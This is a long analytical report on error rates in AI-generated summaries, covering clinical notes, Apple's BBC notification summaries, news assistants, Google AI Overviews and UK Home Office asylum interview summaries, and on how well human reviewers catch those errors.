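Even rare severe errors matter because hospitals may produce very many summaries. At a rate of three per 100, a million summaries would contain 30,000 errors that could cause permanent harm. That rate comes from a sample of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under one to almost nine per 100. A fault in one product can also affect many hospitals. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026), which argues for outside evaluation of such tools, cites a survey in which 80% of US hospitals that use AI had models from the vendor of their record system.

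The severity scores are one doctor's opinion, and another might have been stricter. GPT-4 left out a concern about a Tylenol overdose and a known history of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Both omissions must have scored 3 or less, although an untreated Tylenol overdose can destroy the liver. The sample also excluded patients admitted to the hospital, who were probably sicker, so the same mistakes might have been more dangerous for them.

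### Why another study reports 1.47%

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report a 1.47% rate of unsupported content, which looks almost 30 times better than 42%. They worked for Tortus AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes. They tested GPT-4 on transcripts of mock primary care consultations, using 18 setups with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence of the 450 notes against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

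The 1.47% is a share of sentences, 191 out of 12,999. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so each had an average of 0.42 unsupported sentences. Including contradictions, GPT-4's emergency summaries had 58 unsupported statements in 100 summaries, or 0.58 each. The two studies therefore found similar error rates per document.

At most 36% of the 450 notes contained an unsupported sentence. Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 54 were in the 25 notes produced by one setup, which leaves 137 for the other 425 notes. Even if all 25 of that setup's notes were affected and each of the remaining 137 sentences was in a different note, the total would be 162 notes.

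*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, reports that published rates of unsupported content range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so part of the variation probably comes from differences in what the studies counted.

The omission rate has a different denominator, the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The doctors marked 1,712 of these, or 3.45%, as relevant but missing from the note. This percentage looks low because transcripts are much longer than notes and include small talk that no note should contain, but there were nine omissions for every unsupported sentence.

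Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrected it.

| | Unsupported sentences | Omitted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share that were major | 44% | 17% |

They conclude that unsupported content is more likely than omission to lead to harm. This is true per error, but major omissions were more than three times as common as major unsupported sentences. Omissions also account for about 60% of the harm points in the emergency study. A hospital that measured only unsupported content would therefore miss most of the potential harm found in these two studies.

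Of the unsupported sentences, 43% were inventions and 30% were negations of something relevant from the consultation. The negations appeared mostly in the plan for the patient's care. If a doctor tells a patient to take a drug and the plan has the opposite, a colleague reading it cannot tell that it is wrong.

The number of errors depended heavily on the setup. In one series of prompts, adding instructions on headings and style cut major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes. Extracting a list of facts before writing the note raised major unsupported sentences from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with a structured prompt. But the researchers improved their prompts by testing them repeatedly on the same small set of consultations, so the best ones may do worse on new patients. The overall rate of 1.47% is hard to apply to any product because it pools good setups with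 bad ones.

### Summaries of real hospital records

A hospital record may contain years of notes by many people, unlike a consultation transcript, which is short and complete. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on IP Insights, a summarizer used in seven hospitals. It is part of the record system made by the American company Epic. The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

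A claim-by-claim detector, developed on 30 summaries and compared with physicians' judgments on five more, flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in the remaining 671 summaries as unsupported. This is a share of claims, so the headline's "twelve percent of time" is misleading. With about 60 claims per summary, the average summary had about seven flagged claims, and far more than 12% of summaries probably had at least one.

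The detector and the physicians agreed on 96.95% of the 295 claims in the five test summaries. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be between about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, and about 15%, if every one was a missed error. Five summaries are very few for such an estimate, but seven flagged claims per summary is still far more than the 0.42 unsupported sentences per note in the mock consultations, and the different units cannot explain a gap of that size. Longer and messier sources may be part of the reason. The 12% measures only frequency, and many of the flagged claims could be harmless.

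On average, the tool used 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Hospital notes are often repetitive, and many have no bearing on the current illness, so Yesil Science is too harsh in calling this cherry-picking. But if the tool skips an important note, its summary may omit something the doctor needs. The output was also unstable. When the tool summarized the same case twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

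In a survey of clinicians, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking, and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient.

Smaller trials with real records also found frequent errors, though few were serious. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (2026), clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of the summaries that GPT-4o wrote from patients' files, and 45% were not thorough enough. A few errors were relevant to treatment. The medical information service epocrates describes a pilot at Stanford in which software drafted summaries overnight. Doctors reported missing information in 25% of cases, factual mistakes in 20% and made-up content in 2%. Even a more faithful model would have missed some of the information, because some events happened after the software wrote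 its draft and some test results were stored outside the notes it could read.

The 2% is not directly comparable with the 42% from San Francisco. Busy doctors reporting problems as they work will notice fewer errors than reviewers assigned to find them, and the Stanford software had no redacted gaps to fill.

### Comparison with summaries by doctors

Williams (2026), who studied summaries of clinical trials, argues that even a low rate of unsupported content is unacceptable in medicine, because one invented result or missing side effect can distort a prescribing decision. Clinicians do not meet this standard either. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript as the model, the clinicians' notes had slightly more unsupported content but fewer omissions than the model's.

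Asgari and colleagues also say that their best setups made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. This comparison is weak because the two studies may have counted errors differently, and because selecting the best of 18 setups makes it look better than it is.

The largest direct comparison here is *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, by Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026). They paired 292 discharge summaries by doctors at a Dutch university hospital with unedited versions that GPT-4o wrote inside Epic's record system. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which summary was GPT-4o's. Ratings for correctness did not differ significantly, with a median of 5 out of 5 for both. GPT-4o's summaries were more concise but less complete.

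The raters also said whether they would trust each summary in routine care. Both raters trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 85.3%. At least one rater distrusted 43 of GPT-4o's summaries, compared with 13 of the doctors', and both distrusted nine of GPT-4o's. Two sets of summaries can have the same median score even if one contains many more summaries that a clinician would refuse to use. The comparison may have favored the doctors, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finished letter, and doctors who finish on time may write better letters.

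Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested an earlier Epic tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 100 admissions in New York. Trainee doctors had three minutes to improve each summary, whether a doctor or the tool had written it. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions without knowing their origin. They found the tool's versions more complete but more prone to invented or wrong content. The doctor's version was better on this second measure in 52 of 200 comparisons, though only slightly better in 43 of those, and the tool's version was better in 19. The remaining comparisons showed no difference.

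Many of the tool's mistakes concerned the order of events. The tool had to summarize summaries of the notes because the models of the time could not read a whole record at once. Small and colleagues say newer models do not need this workaround. At least one of the researchers worked for Epic.

Results for emergency medicine are mixed. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), model-written notes for passing patients to another team scored 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and 4.52 for correctness, while physicians' notes scored 4.50 and 4.90. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), blinded raters found a model's one-line summaries more accurate and complete than physicians'. A single line offers few opportunities for error, so this result may not extend to a full discharge summary.

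Sometimes the alternative to a generated summary is no summary. Williams and colleagues cite research in which patients sent home without a summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. The missing summary may not have been the cause, since a ward too busy to write summaries may also give worse care. But a hospital that often sends patients home without a summary could benefit from summarization software even if it makes some mistakes.

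### Harm to patients

None of these studies reports that an error in a generated summary harmed a patient, and most could not have detected such harm. The consultations in Asgari and colleagues' study were simulated, and nobody used the San Francisco or Dutch summaries to treat patients. Studies rarely even estimate potential harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

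Harm would be hard to measure even in a hospital that uses such software every day. Suppose that 3% of patients are injured by their care, and that faulty summaries raise this to 3.1% (both figures are invented). A trial would need about 460,000 patients in each group to detect the increase reliably by the usual statistical standards. Hospitals could instead trace individual injuries back to faulty summaries, but only if someone noticed the errors.

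## Errors in news, search and asylum summaries

People who read a generated summary on a phone or a search page seldom open the source, whereas a doctor who doubts a summary can usually open the patient's record. Some people harmed by an error do not know that a summary exists.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

In late 2024, Apple added notification summaries to its phones as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. The phone condenses several alerts from one app into a line or two. This summary appears beside the app's icon, so a summary of BBC alerts looks as if the BBC sent it.

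In December 2024, one of these summaries began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. The rest of the summary, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate. In January 2025, a summary of another BBC alert stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had only reached the final. He later won, but the summary was still unfaithful to the alert. A third named Rafael Nadal as a tennis player who had come out as gay, although the story was about a Brazilian player.

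The BBC complained to Apple after the first case. It said its audiences had to be able to trust anything published in its name, including notifications, and later added that some summaries completely contradicted its reporting. Apple first responded by promising to label summarized text more clearly, which would have helped readers recognize text written by software but not judge whether it was true.

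On 16 January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of its iPhone software, iOS 18.3. Summaries for other apps, such as messages, stayed on but now appeared in italics. Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26, released in September 2025. Users now choose whether to turn them on, and Apple warns that summarizing may change the meaning of a headline.

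There is no public figure for how often the summaries were wrong, but the case shows how such errors do damage. The false headlines harmed the people they named and the reputation of the BBC, which had not written them. A reader could find the error by opening the original alerts, but the feature is meant to save people from doing that, and some may remember the false line after dismissing the notification. The BBC could not correct the error because the phone produced the summary after the alert had left the BBC. It could learn of a false summary only if a reader reported it, and it had no way to reach the others who had seen it.

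### Assistants that answer news questions

Besides shortening text, AI assistants such as ChatGPT search for articles, choose among them, combine what they find and attach links. They can go wrong at each step. Two tests by broadcasters measured the resulting errors.

For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Some 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong dates or numbers, and 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

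The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC then ran a larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from the free versions of the same four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The last two figures add up to 51%, which is 6 points above 45%, so at least 6% of the answers had both.

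In a sourcing error, a correct answer links to an article on another subject or credits a broadcaster with something it never reported. This differs from a summary error, in which the answer links to the right article but misreports it. In the BBC's test, Copilot wrote that the French rape victim Gisèle Pelicot had uncovered the crimes against her after suffering blackouts and memory loss. She actually learned of them when police showed her videos they had found on her husband's devices.

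The "accuracy" category includes both summary errors and the use of outdated information. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT named Francis as pope several weeks after his death. An article from March 2025 would have fully supported that answer, so the fault was in the choice of source. The 45% and 20% figures therefore do not measure the rate of unsupported content in summaries. The 13% figure for quotations comes closest, since anyone can check whether an article contains the quoted words, but it covers only quotations.

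The distinction also changes how the assistants compare. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, but mostly because of poor sourcing. A developer could lower that figure a great deal by fixing the links, without making the summaries any more faithful. The broadcasters also had an obvious interest in the results, because they were judging how other companies used their journalism.

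These errors harm both the reader and the broadcaster named in the answer. A reader can discover a bad summary by following a correct link, but a sourcing error prevents this check. The errors are also hard to correct because the assistant writes a new answer for each person. A broadcaster can correct its own article and complain to the developer, but it cannot find or amend the answers people have already read.

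### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews put a generated answer above the ordinary search results, with links to the pages it cites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis, put the share of unsupported claims in these answers at about one in nine. News reports in November 2026, such as Petrova's *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (2026), repeated the figure.

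Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 searches taken from Google's lists of trending queries in the United States. An overview appeared for 7,583 of these, or 13.7%. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the queries that were questions and 9.5% of those that were not. The researchers also collected the text of the pages that each overview cited, typically eight.

A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, judged the overviews. It split them into single claims, then compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. This produced 98,020 verdicts on 7,491 overviews, sorted into five categories.

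| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) | 2.7% |
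| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0%. Despite their label, the "omitted" claims are extrinsic errors, not omissions.

The result looks worse when counted by overview. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, and the other 58% contained at least one unsupported claim. Overviews averaged about 13 claims, so if unsupported claims occurred independently, about 78% of overviews would have contained at least one. The unsupported claims must therefore be concentrated in fewer overviews. In 205 overviews (2.7%), the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

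Xu and colleagues give several reasons why 11% may be too high. They did not collect posts and videos from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, although overviews often cite them. If those sources supported every "omitted" or "incorrect" claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is too generous, because a claim that one cited page contradicts is still in doubt even if a video supports it. If the missing sources supported only the "omitted" claims, the rate would be about 6.7%.

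Some pages had also changed before the researchers copied them. An overview might give the right temperature from a live weather feed, but the cited page would show a different one a few hours later. In the climate category, which is mostly weather queries, the pages supported only 48% of claims. That category had only 128 overviews, so it can't explain much of the total.

The method could also miss errors because the model did not extract every claim. A manual check of 100 overviews found that it had extracted only about 83% of their facts, and it is unknown how many of the missing facts had support. Two annotators reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient. This is good evidence that Grok's verdicts matched the collected pages, though 20 cases per label is a small sample. The review could not detect errors caused by missing or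 changed pages, because the annotators used the same texts as Grok.

The rate for real searches is therefore probably between 5% and the low teens, and it may differ for queries that are not trending. More than half of the sampled queries were about sports.

The cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims in health overviews, the best result for any subject, though the sample of 74 overviews was one of the smallest. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements to subjects where errors are dangerous. Rare health errors can still be serious. Search Engine Journal describes an investigation by *The Guardian* in which an overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A woman who believed this might ignore her symptoms after a normal result. Google disputed the newspaper's examples and its conclusions.

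### How Google answers its critics

Google (2024) said that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way other language-model products might, and that errors usually come from misread queries, nuances of language or a lack of good information on the web. The 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicts are hard to reconcile with this, although a misread nuance could explain some of them, perhaps including the Moon "orbit".

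*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) summarizes a more detailed explanation of the process that Google published in November 2026. The system finds pages through ordinary search and gives the model snippets from them. The model may run further searches on parts of the question. It then writes the answer and links to pages that support it. Which links appear also depends on the layout of the page and the variety of the sources.

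This suggests two ways an unsupported claim could arise. A snippet may lack a qualification that appears further down the page, much as a summary may drop "in adults with mild asthma". Or a claim may come from a page that the model used but the overview does not link to. Such a claim might be true and faithful to its source, but a reader who follows the links will not find it.

Google does not appear to have published a reply to Xu and colleagues. It did respond to an earlier test of 4,326 searches that the AI start-up Oumi ran for *The New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of answers were correct with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not confirm rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of all answers that were both correct and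 confirmed fell from about 54% to 40%.

A Google spokesperson told The Deep View that the study had "serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). The company objected that one AI system had graded another, that the benchmark was old and full of errors, and that the questions did not reflect what people search for.

Only some of this applies to the later study. It too used a model as judge, but people checked a sample of the verdicts and found no false alarms among 60. It tested whether Google's own citations supported the text, so it did not rely on a benchmark's answers. Its queries were trending searches, which many people had typed but which are not typical of all searches.

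Most of the errors in an overview affect the reader, who could in principle find them by checking the linked pages. Each overview also carries a note advising people to double-check it, according to the Miami Herald. In practice, checking 13 claims against eight pages takes longer than an ordinary search. Overviews also make people less likely to open any page. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

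Site owners have somewhat more recourse than readers. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* includes advice for owners whose content an overview misattributes. Owners may also have recourse in court, since a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false answers in AI Overviews, as Bonk reports in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026). But a correction reaches only later readers. It can also be hard to establish what an earlier reader saw, because the same search could produce different summaries at different times, as *The Guardian* found.

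### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarize the interviews in which people explain why they need protection. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and the summary is meant to help the caseworker grasp a case quickly or return to it after a break. An error in these summaries could matter far more than one in a news alert. If a summary leaves out a threat or puts it in the wrong year, the caseworker may think the claim is weaker than it is or wrongly believe that the claimant was inconsistent.

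The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot that ran in two decision-making units for eight weeks from May 2024 and another eight from September. Caseworkers who used the summarization tool logged 334 cases, and a smaller comparison group logged 95. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, so the figure combines unsupported content with omissions.

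Caseworkers using the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, according to times they recorded themselves. Some saved little time because the summaries had no references to the supporting passages, so they had to search the transcript to check any sentence they doubted. The designers had left references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple.

After the first phase, 26 users answered a survey, and 23% of them (about six people) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. They had doubts even though they had seen only the summaries that passed the specialists' review.

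The Home Office checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found similar quality, with no failures that reviewers attributed to the tool. But specialists had already screened each summary and removed those most likely to cause a bad decision. Caseworkers now receive summaries without this screening, so the pilot's result may not apply to current use.

The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026, the responsible minister said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). A week earlier, Norris had cited the pilot's 9% and 23% figures when asked about error rates. The tool runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

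### The later sample

In October 2026, the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group published figures from live use in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it took the figures from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information requests.

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22%, or about 45, failed a first assessment. The specialists examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 failed.

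It is unclear how the two stages relate. The second covered more summaries than had failed the first, so it did not only recheck the failures. Open Rights Group divides the 30 by the full 203 and gets 15%. If the second stage gave the final results and the other 147 summaries were sound, 15% is the better estimate of the failure rate. If the second stage found new faults in summaries that had passed the first, the total would be higher than 22%.

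Both percentages are well above the pilot's 9%, but the pilot may have measured something different. The Home Office's criteria for a failure are not public, and specialists in 2026 may have applied a stricter standard than those in 2024. It is also unclear whether they picked the 203 summaries at random. The comparison is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it does not show that the tool got worse.

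Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 summaries checked were about 0.3% of those produced in the period, assuming some 70,000 cases. If 15% to 22% of all the summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received between 10,000 and 15,000 unfit summaries. In the pilot, specialists caught the faulty summaries they recognized before anyone used them, but in live use more than 99% of summaries reach a caseworker without that check.

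A companion tool that finds and summarizes Home Office guidance on claimants' countries has even less oversight. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. By August, another minister had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

### The Home Office's reply

Responding for the Home Office, Norris told Parliament that nobody can use the tool to decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. Regular quality checks on decisions also cover whether the caseworker considered every document. This reply came before the October report, so it does not address the later sample.

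The rule is a real safeguard if caseworkers follow it, because the whole transcript contains every fact that the summary omits or distorts. But the tool is supposed to save time on reading the transcript, so careful reading reduces the saving. Caseworkers could read the whole transcript and still save time if the summaries mainly help them find their way around a familiar case. The pilot did not measure how much of each transcript they read. Caseworkers told interviewers that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people may not notice when a first impression shapes how they read what follows.

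It is also uncertain whether the tool has made the system faster. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that, by Open Rights Group's calculation, the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, the mix of cases and changes in policy could all have caused this, so the figures do not show that the tool slowed decisions. However, the 23 minutes saved per case in a pilot had not produced a visible gain nationally.

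The claimant bears the consequences of an error, which may include deportation to a country where they are in danger. A caseworker can find the error by comparing the summary with the transcript. The claimant knows best what they said, but can't spot the error or ask for a correction because the Home Office does not tell claimants that software has summarized their case. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 concluded that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data may breach British data protection law.

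## Whether people catch the errors when they check

The Home Office relies on caseworkers to catch errors in its summaries, and hospitals usually rely on the doctor who signs the document. Both safeguards work only if reviewers find the errors. The few studies that have tested this suggest that reviewers remove most invented statements but miss many errors that look ordinary.

### What a check requires

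To catch an unsupported claim, a reader has to notice that it needs checking, find the relevant passage in the source and compare the two. The step at which readers fail depends on the kind of error.

Readers often fail to notice an error that looks normal. If a summary of the asthma trial has "12 months" in place of "12 weeks", anyone who looks up the figure will see the mistake at once, but nothing in the sentence suggests looking it up. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, a study of clinicians' changes to notes drafted by software, they often corrected names, drug doses and details of tests, but the study could count only the errors they noticed. Omissions may be even harder to notice, according to *For the record*, a review of research on similar software.

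An invented detail makes the second step difficult because there is no passage to find. The reader can confirm that the passage is missing only by reading the whole source, which takes seconds for the three sentences on the asthma trial and hours for a long patient record.

People who check a summary against its source tend to miss an error when part of the claim is right. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, one AI-generated summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, so a reader who looked it up would have found a match. But the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. A clinician caught the false reason by going back to the full record.

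### What doctors removed and what they left in

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial in a children's emergency department, which researchers released as a preprint in October 2026. They assigned 153 children to one of two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 in the template group and 58 in the model group.

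| Error in the model's drafts | Number | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Reviewers therefore missed 20 of these 44 errors. Both percentages are rough because there were only 22 errors of each kind, but the gap between them is too large to attribute to chance, unless a few clinicians or a few recurring abbreviations account for most of the misses.

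The gap probably exists because an addition is an extra statement, which a doctor who has just seen the child may well know is wrong, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where the reader expects a medical term. For example, doctors use "NAD" for both "no abnormality detected" and "no acute distress" (this example is not from the trial). Both phrases sound reassuring, so a busy doctor may not notice the wrong one. A later reader could conclude that an examination had found nothing, when the doctor had only noted that the child looked comfortable.

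Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts but missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong expansions. A hospital that measured oversight by the share of drafts edited would conclude that clinicians were reviewing them carefully. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the final records to find the errors that remain.

The researchers rated none of the discrepancies left in the trial's final records as seriously consequential in either group, and families understood the documents about equally well. But finding no serious discrepancies in 58 documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The trial also covered only one department and did not follow the children's later health.

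A study at a South Korean hospital, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found a similar pattern for invented content. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases manually and, after an hour's break, edited a model's drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A single error is very little evidence, and the physicians had an unusual advantage because they had just written their own notes on the same patient.

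The drafts also had omissions in six cases. In their own handwritten notes, the physicians had left out the same item 21 times out of 36, so the missing items were probably not very important, and a physician's review would often not restore them. Editing made the drafts slightly less complete. The urgent care journal JUCM reports that independent raters scored the drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before editing and 4.23 after, compared with 4.03 for the handwritten notes.

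Human review has done better on speech recognition. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors come from misheard words, which are easy to notice because they often make no sense in context. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well people catch errors in fluent summaries.

In everyday use, the amount of checking varies widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors, 141 of whom used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. About 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. Some 41% corrected nearly all of their documentation, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. Doctors who made few corrections may have better software or may check less closely, and the survey results don't show which. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but they could judge only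 the errors they had found.

### Checking from memory

A doctor reviewing a note after a consultation, or an employee reading a meeting summary, may have only memory to check it against. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether a wrong summary can change what people remember.

In a study reported in Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), participants watched a 25-second animation of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. One to two days later, they read a summary that was either accurate or named the wrong sign, then answered 12 two-choice questions. Among the 328 people who remained after attention checks, 83.6% of those given an accurate summary remembered the key detail correctly, compared with 44.8% of those given a misleading one.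 It made no difference whether participants believed that a person or an AI model had written the summary, and neither trust in AI nor familiarity with it protected them.

They remembered the rest well. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 96.6% correctly answered whether the scene took place by day or night.

The 39-point gap probably overstates the damage from the misleading summary. People with the accurate version had just read the right answer, so the 83.6% includes any help it gave them. The timing may also have increased the effect. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 experiment with the same two signs, in which misleading information did more harm when people received it just before the test, as they did here. Some participants may never have noticed the sign, and so relied on the summary without losing a real memory. Either way, someone who is supposed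 to catch errors leaves the wrong sign uncorrected.

The researchers also had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarize the videos, and 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car had hit the pedestrian. This result does not apply to text, because the models had to recognize the collision in the video, while a written report of the accident would state it. The researchers created the misleading summaries in the memory test by editing the wrong sign into generated summaries, so that test measures the effect of one planted, plausible mistake.

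The misleading summary's effect on readers is more likely to carry over to text, and a smaller experiment supports this. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* explains that participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read a summary by GPT-4o or discussed the article with it, and in half of these groups the model mixed in false information. People who received the misleading summaries or chats remembered less of the article's actual content and were less confident about the true facts they did recall, according to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*. The MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, reports that misleading conversations produced more false memories than misleading text. Each group had only 36 people, and here too the errors were deliberate.

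Both experiments tested memory without the source at hand. A caseworker with the interview transcript open is much better placed to catch errors, but only in the claims they look up.

### Tools that help reviewers

Software can make checking easier by linking each claim to the source passage it is based on. The lack of such links slowed caseworkers in the Home Office pilot. In a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues, highlighting the source text reduced the time users spent editing legal summaries and increased their trust in them. But readers who trust a summary may check it less, so the added trust is useful only if the summaries are reliable.

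Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, go further with a prototype for lawyers. A deposition is a transcript of testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial, and the nine in their collection average about 3,760 lines. The tool works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the key facts in the deposition, with the page and line numbers for each.
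2. The model compares the summary with this list and marks every fact as fully present, partly present or missing.
3. It also judges whether the passages that the summary cites support its statements.

In one example, the summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited passage gives the amount but does not specify life insurance, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient. A reader checking only for the number would have found it and might have moved on. The tool suggests changes but leaves every edit to the lawyer.

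The list of missing facts is the most useful part because it shows the reviewer omissions that are not visible in the summary itself. However, if the model leaves a missing fact off the list, the reviewer has no sign of the omission. Farzi and colleagues have not tested the prototype with lawyers, so there is no measured gain in accuracy or time.

Citations alone do not solve the problem of omissions. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians gave 85% of 62 summaries high marks for citing their sources, but many of the same summaries left out relevant information. Readers can use links or verbatim quotes to confirm what is in a summary, but not to find a note that the model left out.

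### How long a check takes

No published study appears to have compared the time it takes to check a summary fully with the time it takes to read the source. *For the record* notes that even measurements of editing time are uncommon.

Two of the annotation studies allow a rough comparison between the time it takes to check a summary and the time it takes to read the source. Rashkin and colleagues' trained annotators took more than four minutes to judge a short news summary, partly because they also had to judge whether it was understandable. An average CNN/DailyMail article takes about three minutes to read at 250 words a minute. For books, Kim and colleagues' readers had already read the books and needed about 11 hours to judge five summaries, or a little over two hours each. Anyone who hadn't read the book would need about six more hours to read it.

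Checking a summary is more worthwhile when the source is long and every claim links to its passage. A deposition of 3,760 lines, at eight words a line, takes about two hours to read. Suppose its summary makes 60 claims (this number and the checking times are invented). If the lawyer needs two minutes to find and compare the passage for each claim, checking also takes two hours and saves no time. If links cut this to 15 seconds per claim, checking takes 15 minutes. An 800-word emergency note takes about three minutes to read, while checking even 20 linked claims at the same speed would take five. Reading the note would be quicker and would also reveal any omissions.

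Clinicians in practice seem to check less than this. In simulations that *For the record* cites, they spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Reading the transcript of a 15-minute consultation would take about nine minutes, so clinicians who edit this quickly probably rely largely on memory.

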